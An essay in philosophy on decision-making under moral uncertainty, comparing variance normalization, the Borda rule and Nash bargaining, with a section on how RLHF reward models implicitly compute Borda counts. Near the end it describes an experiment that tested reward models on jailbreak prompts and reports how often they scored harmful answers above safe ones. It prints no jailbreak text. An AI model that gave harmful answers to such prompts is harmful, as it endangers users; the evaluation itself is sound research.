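Suppose an agent has 99.9999 per cent credence in utilitarianism and the rest in a near-absolutist view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. It seems natural to assume that both views value a life equally. On that assumption, the second view's penalty for lying is still worth 10⁹⁴ lives after it is multiplied by a credence of one in a million, so the agent should refuse to lie even to save everyone on Earth. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes the general danger that a few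 theories with low credence can determine everything an agent does.

The same thing can happen with less exotic theories. *Moral Uncertainty* quotes a case from Brian Hedden in which an agent could raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If one unit of average happiness counts the same as one unit of total happiness, the agent should do it unless its credence in average utilitarianism exceeds 99.9999999916 per cent. One could instead make the two theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, but then average utilitarianism would determine almost every real decision.

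With equal variances, the size of the near-absolutist's penalty for lying no longer matters. Suppose one option in a hundred involves a lie. The near-absolutist's scores fall into two groups, and their standard deviation is about a tenth of the gap between the groups, however wide the gap is. A lie therefore lowers an option's score by about 10 standard deviations, or 0.00001 after multiplying by the tiny credence in this view. Saving one life outweighs this if the standard deviation of the utilitarian's scores is below about 100,000 lives, which seems plausible for a private person's decisions, though perhaps not for a head of government's.

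The protection has limits. The fewer options a theory forbids, the more standard deviations each forbidden option falls below the permitted ones. If only one option in a million involved a lie, that option would fall 1,000 standard deviations below the rest. A theory with little credence can therefore still decide the rare cases with the highest stakes by its standards, but it can no longer decide nearly every case. Normalization also doesn't help with improbable outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that a minute probability of an astronomically good result can dominate the choices even of someone who has no doubts about morality.

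Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they agree that it can guide a fair settlement or prevent a takeover. *Moral Uncertainty* adds that candidates that already share a unit should be normalized as a group. If the agent split W into two theories that measured welfare in the same unit but covered different beings, giving each the same variance would discard what the agent knew about how they compare.

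### Distance from indifference

In the first argument for variance, a candidate's influence is measured by its distance from an indifferent function, which gives every option the same score and so cannot affect the choice.

To define the distance, one treats the scores as coordinates. R becomes the point (20, 18, 15, 0, 2) in a five-dimensional space. The indifferent functions are the points with five equal coordinates, such as (17, 17, 17, 17, 17), and together they form a straight line. The ordinary, or Euclidean, distance from R to the point (a, a, a, a, a) is the square root of

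(20 − a)² + (18 − a)² + (15 − a)² + (0 − a)² + (2 − a)².

This sum is smallest when a is the mean, 11, where it comes to 348. R's distance from the line is therefore √348, or 18.65. Since the variance is the same sum divided by the number of options, the distance with n options is √n times the standard deviation. The two are proportional, and because √n is the same for every candidate in a given decision, equal distances require equal variances. (The factor would matter to someone who averaged distances over many decisions, since it would give more weight to those with long lists of options.)

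Other measures of distance lead to other rules. The l1 metric sums the absolute differences between coordinates. The nearest indifferent function under this metric gives every option the median score, so equal distances require an equal *mean absolute deviation from the median*. The maximum metric counts only the largest difference. The nearest indifferent function then gives every option the score halfway between the best and the worst, and the distance is half the range, so the argument supports range normalization.

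| Metric | Nearest indifferent score for R and W | Distances of R and W | Exchange rate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 15 and 12 | 36 and 224 | 0.241 | B |
| Euclidean | 11 and -8.8 | 18.65 and 153.40 | 0.182 | B |
| Maximum | 10 and -40 | 10 and 100 | 0.150 | A |

These three belong to an infinite family. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the Euclidean metric because it is the only one that treats all directions in the space alike, but they grant that others may have different mathematical tastes and that this argument is not enough to establish that variance is the right quantity to equalize. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist present only the Euclidean version and are correspondingly more confident.

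The caution seems right. A direction in this space is a pattern of scores, such as one option far above four equal ones. Treating all directions alike means assuming the disputed claim that any two patterns at the same Euclidean distance from indifference have the same influence.

### Voting power

The second argument is about decisions. In voting theory, a voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the election if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. Candidate value functions have credences instead of single votes, so the analogous question is what happens when the agent raises its credence in a candidate V by a tiny amount p, given complete ignorance about how it divides its credence.

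Let S be the aggregate before the change, and suppose S ranks B just above A, while V ranks A above B. After the change, the aggregate is (1 − p)S + pV. A overtakes B only if B's lead in S is smaller than p/(1 − p) times A's lead in V. For small p, the probability of this is proportional to A's lead in V. The probability that the change affects three or more options at once is of order p², which is negligible.

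Summed over all pairs of options, the probability that the extra credence changes the choice is proportional to the average absolute difference between two options' scores in V. Equalizing this *mean absolute difference* therefore gives all candidates the same chance of being decisive. In the example, this sets the exchange rate at 0.198 and again selects B.

But some changes are worth more than others. By utilitarian standards, preventing a million deaths matters far more than preventing a pinprick. The probability of each change is therefore multiplied by the gain according to V. That gain is again A's lead in V, so each pair of options contributes a squared difference. R puts A 20 units above D and 2 units above B. Extra credence in R is ten times as likely to make A beat D as to make A beat B, and the gain is ten times as large, so the pair A and D counts a hundred times as much as the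 pair A and B. The average squared difference over all pairs is proportional to the variance, so equal influence in this sense requires equal variances.

The gain also needs a unit, since V has none. The proof measures it in the same normalized units that the agent uses to choose, and only variance normalization then gives every candidate the same expected gain. The result depends partly on this unit, because an agent who measured gains as a share of each candidate's range would arrive at a different rule.

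The proof also assumes that, before one knows the credences, every option is equally likely to be ranked first. This is far from true for the agent with R and W, because both functions rank E below A, B and C, so E can never win. Yet the four pairs that include E account for 93 per cent of W's squared differences, compared with 43 per cent of R's. W therefore loses weight mainly because of its supposed influence over contests for first place between E and another option, which cannot occur. One can defend the assumption as a condition of fairness, since it sets the scales before anyone knows which candidates the agent takes seriously. Even so, this second argument seems the better of the two, because it ties influence to what the agent ends up choosing.

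### Clones and the size of an option

A *clone* is an option that every candidate scores exactly like another option. Suppose the agent discovers two ways to carry out E that differ only in the colour of a form. The table now has six rows, two of which score 2 under R and -140 under W. R's standard deviation hardly changes, at 8.32, but W's rises to 79.45. The exchange rate falls to 0.157, and the choice switches from B to A. (Copying any one of the other four options would leave B as the choice.) Clones don't change a candidate's range, because its highest and lowest scores stay the same.

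*Moral Uncertainty* replies that a variance needs a measure, which assigns each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. If the agent divides E into two versions, the two share E's size, and the size-weighted variance stays the same. A measure also lets the rule handle total utilitarianism, which has no finite range but can have a finite variance if the measure assigns extreme options small enough sizes.

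Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this deals with dividing an option but not with adding one. If a second option as bad as E becomes available and has its own size, rather than a share of E's, the variance over the available options changes. He also cites Pivato's complaint, in a review of the book, that the measure is an ad hoc addition that the theory needs but does not justify.

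The agent's choice depends heavily on the size assigned to E. Suppose E has size q and the other four options share the rest equally. The agent should choose D if q is below about 1 per cent, C if it is between 1 and 8 per cent, B if it is between 8 and 27 per cent, and A if it is higher. If all five options are the same size, q is 20 per cent and the agent should choose B. An agent who cannot say how welfare compares with commitments now has to say how large E is, which hardly seems easier.

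### Reversals, clones and distant stars

Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that he, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord found no normalization superior to the others in every respect. The post tests five rules against three requirements: a function and its reverse should get the same weight, adding or removing a clone should change nothing, and the weights should stay the same if two situations the agent might encounter differ only in a detail that every candidate treats as irrelevant.

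| What the rule equalizes | Reversal | Clones | Irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | passes | passes | passes |
| Mean to best | fails | fails | passes |
| Worst to mean | fails | fails | passes |
| Variance | passes | fails | fails |
| Mean absolute difference | passes | fails | fails |

The last column depends on Armstrong's choice to compare whole policies, which specify what the agent will do in each situation it may face. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at home or at work, and has two possible actions in each place. Function F scores the actions at home 0 and 1, and both actions at work 0. Function G scores the actions at work 0 and 1, and both actions at home 0. Each function gives two of the four policies an expected score of 0 and the other two 0.5, so the functions get the same weight.

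Now suppose that the agent, when at work, will notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue. A policy can specify a different action for each colour, so there are now eight policies. G gives two of them an expected score of 0, four a score of 0.25 and two a score of 0.5. Half the policies score the mean, so G's standard deviation falls by a factor of √2 and its weight rises by 41 per cent, even though the star's colour makes no difference to either function.

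Armstrong considers this a big worry, because an agent could then never pick out the relevant facts and ignore the rest. But the broad version of variance normalization seems to avoid the problem, because it averages the variance within each decision instead of comparing policies. G's variance at work is 1/4 whatever the colour of the star, and splitting that decision into two, each half as probable, doesn't change the average.

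In the discussion under the post, one commenter recommended variance because an agent can estimate it from a random sample of policies, whereas finding the best and worst policies may be intractable. Another suggestion was to compute the variance only over the policies that the candidates rank first. In the running example, this leaves only A and D, which are 20 units apart on R and 60 on W. The exchange rate becomes 0.5, and D wins regardless of how many copies of E there are.

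Expected scores cause trouble in one more case, which *Moral Uncertainty* credits to Christian Tarsney. An agent has credence 4/9 in one theory, which scores options X, Y and Z at 20, 10 and 0, and credence 5/9 in a second theory, whose scores depend on an unknown fact. The probability that the second theory is true and gives the scores 20, 10 and 0 is 2/9, and the probability that it is true and gives 0, 10 and 20 is 3/9. Its expected scores are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Normalization stretches this small spread to match the first theory's, and Z wins because the second theory has more credence.

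If the agent then rules out the possibility that the second theory is true and favours X, its credences become 4/7 in the first theory and 3/7 in the second, and X wins. X moves into first place because the agent ruled out a possibility that supported it. The book's tentative solution is to normalize the scores of outcomes first and average over the unknown fact afterwards. X then wins both before and after the agent rules out that possibility.

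### One decision or all of them

The results for B and A above come from the narrow version of the rule. With just two options, this version only compares credences, as equal ranges do, so it can produce the same cycles.

Philosophers disagree about how bad such cycles are. *Moral Uncertainty* cites Arif Ahmed's argument that people with cyclic preferences need not be exploited. Gustafsson replies that a little reasoning backwards from the last choice defeats Ahmed's defence.

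Gustafsson's main objection to the narrow rule uses a case without a cycle. An agent has credence one half in each of two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but it doesn't know which. Afterwards it will choose between a safe option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a bold option, which scores 5 on the theory the argument favoured and 1 on the other. Since there are only two options, under the narrow rule the bold option wins by 0.6 to 0.4, whichever theory the argument supports.

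Suppose the first theory is true. Given the agent's credences, the new argument then has a 0.6 probability of favouring it. On that theory, always choosing the bold option has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and always choosing the safe one scores 4. The same holds if the second theory is true. So the agent knows before reading the argument that, whichever theory is correct, it would do better to choose the safe option both times. This calculation never compares one theory's units with the other's.

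Because it may look suspicious that the options depend on what the agent learns, Gustafsson gives a second version, in which a random event determines which of two choices the agent faces after reading the argument. Here the safe option scores 6 on both theories, and the bold option scores 7 on one theory and 1 on the other. With the same change in credence, the narrow rule has an expected score of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

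The narrow rule fails because it changes the exchange rate between the two theories from one decision to the next. When the argument supports the first theory, the rule makes a gap of 1 on that theory equal to a gap of 3 on the second, and when the argument supports the second theory, the rule does the reverse. At a constant rate the agent could never be bold after both results, because boldness after the first requires a unit of the second theory to be worth less than half a unit of the first, and boldness after the second requires it to be worth more than two units.

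Broad normalization supplies a constant rate and avoids cycles, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord care more that it lets the stakes differ between theories. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. They take the probabilities in their average from the agent's fundamental prior, which it would hold before it had any evidence. If they used its current credences instead, the rate would change as the agent learned, and the agent might have to choose an option knowing that it would regret the choice immediately afterwards.

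Gustafsson finds it implausible that priors from the past should determine what a conscientious person does now. He also rejects normalizing over all the plans that were open at the start, because options the agent can no longer reach would then affect its choice. He favours a fixed exchange rate between the theories over equal variance. An agent that adds up the theories' values at a fixed rate avoids both problems, even if the rate is arbitrary.

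The broad version is also much harder to use, because the agent has to know roughly where B lies among all the options it could ever have had. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this because they are offering a criterion of what is right under uncertainty, not a procedure for working it out. *Moral Uncertainty* gives more importance to usability and tentatively prefers the narrow version, so MacAskill and Ord have supported both positions in print.

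If the average variance over all its possible decisions corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 for R and 30 for W, the agent with R and W has an exchange rate of 0.4 and should choose C. If W's standard deviation is 100 instead, the rate is 0.12 and the agent should choose A.

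## The Borda rule, which counts ranks instead of amounts

Equalizing ranges or variances only makes sense if each candidate value function assigns amounts of value, and some moral theories may not. *Moral Uncertainty* gives Kant's ethics as a plausible example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems meaningless to ask which of the two gaps is larger. A theory that only ranks options in this way is called *ordinal*. Any set of numbers in the right order represents it equally well, so it has no particular range or variance.

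The *Borda rule*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses only the order in which each candidate ranks the options. With five options, each candidate gives 4 points to its top option, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0. The agent multiplies each candidate's points by its credence in that candidate, then adds up the results for each option.

| Option | Points from R | Points from W | 0.4 × R + 0.6 × W |
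|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

C wins, although neither candidate ranks it first. Each candidate gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, so we can also calculate C's score by comparing C with each of the other options. The agent has credence 0.6 that C is better than A, 0.6 that it is better than B, 0.4 that it is better than D, and 1 that it is better than E. These credences add up to 2.6.

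### Theories as voters

MacAskill arrived at the rule through an analogy with elections. Each theory is a voter, its ranking of the options is its ballot, and its number of votes is proportional to the agent's credence in it. Two differences from real elections affect the choice of voting rule. Credences change as the agent learns, so the rule has to work for an electorate that grows and shrinks. And theories are not agents that can misreport their rankings, so the usual complaint about the Borda rule in elections, that it rewards tactical voting, does not apply.

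The main rival is My Favourite Theory, which follows the most probable theory and would choose D in the example. *Moral Uncertainty* argues against it with the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She has 35 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34 per cent in a version of common-sense morality that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31 per cent in a theory of duties that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction.

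Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict, because her credence in utilitarianism is one percentage point higher than in the next most likely theory. Yet a retrial is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option, and she is certain that it is at least the second best. The Borda rule gives the retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. The retrial seems the better answer, and the Borda rule uses the lower parts of the rankings, which My Favourite Theory leaves out.

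Many other voting rules would also choose the retrial, since more than half of Julia's credence favours it over each alternative. Voting theorists call an option that wins all its head-to-head contests a *Condorcet winner*, and many prefer rules that always pick one whenever it exists. MacAskill rejects these rules because they violate what he calls *Updating Consistency*, the condition that raising one's credence in a theory should never make the result worse by that theory's standards. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, he calls this the key reason for preferring the Borda rule.

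The book illustrates the violation with a military commander, Jane, who has to get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, march moderately armed or march heavily armed, and she divides her credence among five theories. One Condorcet rule, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. It first picks marching heavily armed. When new arguments raise Jane's credence in the fifth theory from 1/16 to 1/4, the method switches to bombing the factory, even though the fifth theory ranks that below marching heavily armed. Under the Borda rule, the same change in credence switches the result from bombing the hospital, the fifth theory's last choice, to marching heavily armed, its second choice. According to a theorem by Hervé Moulin, every rule that guarantees victory to a Condorcet winner can produce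 this kind of violation.

Among commonly discussed voting rules, only *scoring rules*, which assign a fixed number of points to each rank, satisfy Updating Consistency. *Moral Uncertainty* adds a condition called Cancellation to single out the Borda rule. Cancellation requires that all the options be equally good choices if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation.

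### Equal gaps between ranks

Suppose an agent has credence one half in a theory that ranks three options X, Y, Z and one half in a theory that ranks them Z, Y, X. Cancellation makes all three equal, which is open to doubt because Y might seem the safer compromise. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that favouring Y would be a form of risk aversion, and that an agent who is neutral about risks to amounts of value should also be neutral about risks to ranks.

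Christian Tarsney argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) that Borda's points are arbitrary unless hidden amounts lie beneath the rankings, in which case the theories were not merely ordinal. To be neutral about ranks, an agent has to assume that a fall from first place to second is exactly as bad as a fall from second to third, and it has no grounds for this in an ordinal theory. If the five ranks earned 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points instead, D would win the example with 6.0 points to C's 4.8, and these points fit the two rankings just as well.

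Equal gaps make sense as a best guess for a theory whose amounts the agent has not managed to find out. If each ranking came from unknown scores drawn uniformly at random from some interval, the expected gap between neighbouring ranks would be the same everywhere. This defence does not extend to a theory that has no amounts to guess.

### Copies of C and the size of an option

The rule is also sensitive to clones. Suppose the agent notices that it can carry out C in four interchangeable ways. There are now eight options, so the top rank is worth 7 points. Tied options equally split the points for the ranks they occupy, so each copy of C gets 3.5 from R and 4.5 from W.

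| Option | Points from R | Points from W | 0.4 × R + 0.6 × W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 3.4 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| C (each of four copies) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

D now wins by 4.2 to 4.1. Each extra copy of C gives D 0.6 points, because W ranks D above it, but gives each other copy of C only 0.5 points, for a tie. C started 0.2 points ahead, so two extra copies produce a draw and a third puts D in front.

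Options that nobody would choose also affect the result. Deleting E makes D win, as it does with equal ranges, and adding an option can make B win. Suppose the agent finds a sixth option with 16 units of R and -10 of W. Both candidates rank it below B, so B gains a point from each. C gains a point only from W, because the new option ranks above C on R. B then beats C by 3.4 to 3.2.

MacAskill repairs the rule with the measure of option sizes that he and his co-authors also use for variance. An option's score from a candidate is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. With five options of size 1/5, C scores 0.24 and B and D score 0.16. Dividing C into four copies of size 1/20 doesn't change these scores. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. Without it, an option could have infinitely many others both above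 and below it, and its score would be infinity minus infinity. Gustafsson raises this problem for a Borda rule over all possible options.

The sizes can still determine the choice. If one option's size varies and the other four share the rest equally, D beats C when C's size is above 3/7 or when E's size is below 1/9. Tarsney doubts that there is any natural way to assign sizes that would keep irrelevant facts about a situation from affecting the result. This doubt seems justified, because the repair gives no way to determine how large an option was before anyone split it.

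Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, makes the same complaint about clones and inferior options in ordinary voting, and derives the sizes from the ballots. One of his rules compares each option with every other option and weights each comparison by how often voters rank that other option first. The sixth option and the extra copies of C would then have no influence, because neither candidate ranks them first.

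### Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney would replace points with a Condorcet method, the *McKelvey uncovered set*. Electowiki's *Uncovered set* defines it this way, leaving ties aside: an option belongs to the set if, for every rival, it beats either the rival or some third option that beats the rival. The agent may choose any option in the set.

In the running example, W has more credence than R, so it decides every head-to-head contest. D beats every other option, so it is the only uncovered one. This stays true however many copies of C the agent lists and whether or not E is available, so the method avoids the clone problem without a measure. It also doesn't use the gaps between ranks. The drawback is that with two candidates the agent follows the more probable one, and R matters only where W is indifferent.

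With more candidates, the method often allows several options. At first, it allows Jane to bomb the hospital, bomb the factory or march heavily armed. After she raises her credence in the fifth theory, marching moderately armed replaces bombing the factory as an allowed option. The fifth theory ranks marching moderately armed first and bombing the factory third, so in this case the change respects Updating Consistency. But she still has three options and needs some other way to choose among them.

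### When strength of preference matters

R and W do give amounts, but the Borda rule discards them. It would treat E the same whether W scored it at -1 or minus a million. In the three-option case that illustrated Lockhart's principle, the rule produces a three-way tie, even though the middle option is close to the best on both theories. For this reason, *Moral Uncertainty* uses the Borda rule only for ordinal theories. For theories that give amounts but share no unit, it uses equal variances. MacAskill had earlier recommended the Borda rule for both kinds of theory.

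An agent may have some theories that only rank options and others that assign amounts. The book then scales the Borda points of the ordinal theories to have the same variance as the scores of the others. If R were only a ranking and W kept its amounts, A would win with 0.64 to B's 0.46, because the equal gaps between Borda ranks exaggerate R's slight preference for A over B. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, describes such mixtures as a general problem, because a good rule must both apply to a theory and use the information it provides, and most rules do this for only some theories. He tentatively prefers to combine theories in stages. The book rejects a version of this approach because it violates Updating Consistency.

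Ignoring amounts is an advantage when nobody can check them. Multiplying all of W's scores by a million changes none of its ranks. With five options, the near-absolutist view of lying, held with a credence of one in a million, can change one option's lead over another by at most 4 millionths of a point. Someone who wants to increase a theory's influence therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its stakes. They could still increase its influence by adding suitable options to the list, so the protection depends on how well the agent controls what counts as an option.

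### Reward models that compute a Borda count

Developers of language models have been using the Borda rule without choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and developers fit a *reward model*, a function that scores answers so as to predict the comparisons. They then train the language model to give answers with high scores. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at

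e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger difference predicts a more one-sided result.

The formula assumes that all the comparisons come from one function. In practice the people who make them differ, and the same person may follow different instructions on different days. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a comparison favours an answer over the alternatives.

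The proof assumes that the developers have unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. If the scores predict fewer wins for an answer than it gets, raising its score improves the fit, and if they predict too many, lowering it does. At the best fit, every answer's predicted total of wins therefore equals its actual total. If answer a has a higher score than answer b, the formula predicts that a beats b more than half the time and does better than b against each of the other answers. So a's predicted total is higher than b's, and its actual total must be higher too. The theorem also holds when the developers add a penalty for large scores, which they must do if the best fit would otherwise require infinite scores.

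If 40 per cent of comparisons followed R and 60 per cent followed W, the actual totals would be the Borda scores, which are 2.6 for C, 2.4 for B and D, 2.2 for A and 0.4 for E. The fitted scores are about 0.18 for C, 0 for B and D, -0.18 for A and -2.2 for E. Training on the fitted scores would favour C, but they don't show that E is 140 units below A under W.

Even when a majority of people prefer the answer with the higher average score in every pair, the reward model can still give its highest score to a different answer. In an example equivalent to one from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of people score three answers as follows.

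| Answer | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

X has by far the highest average, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to Y and to Z. The reward model still ranks Y first, because 90 per cent of people prefer Y to Z.

No method of fitting comparisons can always recover the average scores. Suppose everyone scores one answer at 0. If half the people score a second answer at 3 and the other half at -1, its average is 1. If half score it at 1 and the other half at -3, its average is -1. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two. The Borda order matches the order by average score when the differences between people behave like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every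 answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. It replaces each person's score for an answer with the share of answers that the person ranks below it, counting ties as half, and then averages over people. When most of a person's scores lie near the middle, this shrinks the extreme ones. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, although the few customers who need it lose a great deal. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to give in to whichever group has the most extreme preferences.

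Reward models also have the clone problem. The theorem assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. If some answers come up more often, the same argument yields a Borda count in which each answer's size is its share of the draws. The sampling procedure therefore provides the measure that MacAskill's repair requires, though nobody chose it for that purpose. If more than 3/7 of the sampled answers were copies of C, the reward model would rank D first.

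*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learning methods that combine preferences, extends the point beyond reward models. It argues that every training objective based on preferences, including those that train a language model directly on comparisons, contains a collective decision rule, and that the common objectives inherit the Borda rule's known failures, such as passing over a Condorcet winner. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model's possible answers form a vast, structured space, and the model changes while developers collect data. This limits how literally one can apply the theorem, which assumes a finite list of answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The sizes are also harder to control, because the mix of answers changes with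 the model.

MacAskill could set tactical voting aside, but it is a problem here because the voters are people. Someone who understands the rule can misreport a preference to move the reward model toward what they want. Developers could choose another rule, but comparison data limits their options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that developers can compute from the share of people who prefer one answer to the other in each pair. Some Condorcet methods, including Tarsney's uncovered set, also need only these shares.

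### An experiment with two kinds of instructions

In a test on artificial data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and one above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The average value rose steadily to 1, but the Borda count dropped by half at 0.8. The learned scores followed the Borda count.

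They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. In some comparisons people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in others the less harmful one. The reward models could at first infer from the prompt which standard people had used, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

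| Training data | Method | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show results for the proposed remedy, a reward model that gives each answer a probability distribution over ten possible scores instead of a single score. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, because the two kinds of comparison give conflicting results for it. The cautious version judges each answer by the score it has only a 1 per cent chance of falling below. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers compared with the standard method, but lowered helpfulness by 2 percentage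 points. A second version, which fitted a bell curve to each answer, reduced the preference for harmful answers less, from 25.1 to 20.3 per cent.

The artificial test is more direct evidence for the theorem than the jailbreak results. Those results fit the theorem, but any method that blended the two standards might give a figure between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original human labels, it agreed with them only 63 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

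## Bargaining and the moral parliament

Methods that equalize ranges, equalize variances or count ranks put the candidate value functions on a common scale before adding them. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, doesn't need a common scale. We imagine a representative for each candidate, who cares only about that candidate's scores, and work out what the representatives would agree to. Two people can reach a deal without knowing which of them wants it more, so the agent with R and W may not need to know how commitments compare with welfare.

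### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard rule for predicting such deals in 1950. It requires a *disagreement point*, the outcome assumed to follow if the bargainers reach no agreement. A bargainer's gain from an option is the option's score minus the disagreement point's score. Nash's rule picks the option or lottery with the largest product of gains among those that leave nobody worse off than disagreement.

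Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the rule to moral theories and raise each gain to the power of the agent's credence. For R and W, the agent maximizes

(R(x) − R(d))^0.4 × (W(x) − W(d))^0.6,

where x is an option or lottery and d is the disagreement point. A 1 per cent increase in W's gain raises this product by about 0.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in R's gain raises it by about 0.4 per cent. The rule therefore compares percentages, which have no unit. If the agent divides all of W's scores by ten, every product shrinks by the same factor, 10^0.6, and the largest product is still the largest. A constant added to W cancels when the agent subtracts the disagreement score.

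The exponents also ensure that counting one theory as two doesn't change the result. If the agent split W into two identical theories with credences 0.2 and 0.4, the product of their gains raised to those powers would equal W's gain raised to the power 0.6.

Nash's original rule does not use credences. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out the four axioms from which Nash derived it. First, rescaling a bargainer's scores does not change the result. Second, no other possible agreement is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Third, bargainers in identical positions do equally well. Fourth, removing a possible agreement that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change the result. Unequal credences break the symmetry in the third axiom, which is why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt need the exponents.

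### Weights as an output

The product rises whenever one gain rises and the other does not fall, so the solution always lies on the Pareto frontier. Once the agent allows lotteries, the frontier in the example consists of three straight edges, from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. Every point on it maximizes a weighted sum of R and W for some positive weights. For the Nash solution, those weights are each candidate's credence divided by its gain, which makes the exchange rate

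λ = (0.6 / W's gain) / (0.4 / R's gain) = 1.5 × R's gain / W's gain.

Range and variance normalization also divide credences, by a range or a standard deviation that the agent can compute before choosing. This formula divides them by the gains at the solution, so the agent learns the weights only by solving the bargaining problem.

Suppose the disagreement point is E, so that failure to agree means disaster for welfare. Choosing A would give R a gain of 18 and W a gain of 140. The exchange rate at A is 1.5 × 18/140 = 0.193, which is above the 1/6 at which moving from A to B becomes worthwhile. At B the gains are 16 and 152 and the rate is 0.158, which is below 1/6, so going all the way to B is too far. The bargaining rule therefore selects a lottery that gives B with probability 0.733 and A otherwise, where the rate is exactly 1/6. At that rate A, B and every mixture of them have the same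 weighted total, so maximizing a weighted sum would allow this lottery but would not favor it over A, B or any other mixture.

All of this assumes that the credences are the same whichever option the agent considers. Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that context should affect how much each moral theory counts. Consequentialist theories, for example, assume that an agent can tell what its actions will bring about, and often it can't. Szabo and Modgil show that accounting for such factors can violate even a weak Pareto principle. They explain the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

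In an invented example, option X scores 10 on a consequentialist theory and 4 on a theory of duties, while option Y scores 9 and 3, so X is better on both. If X's effects are so hard to predict that the consequentialist theory gets a weight of 0.2 for X but 0.8 for Y, and the theory of duties gets the remaining weight, the ranking reverses, with X totaling 5.2 and Y 7.8. Szabo and Modgil take the violation to reveal a limit of methods that ignore context. One could equally take it as a reason to put the uncertainty about X's effects into X's scores and leave the weights alone.

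### What happens without an agreement

In a wage negotiation, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Moral theories do not negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think there is no such fact for an agent who is unsure about morality. The agent has to pick a disagreement point that makes the bargaining rule give good answers.

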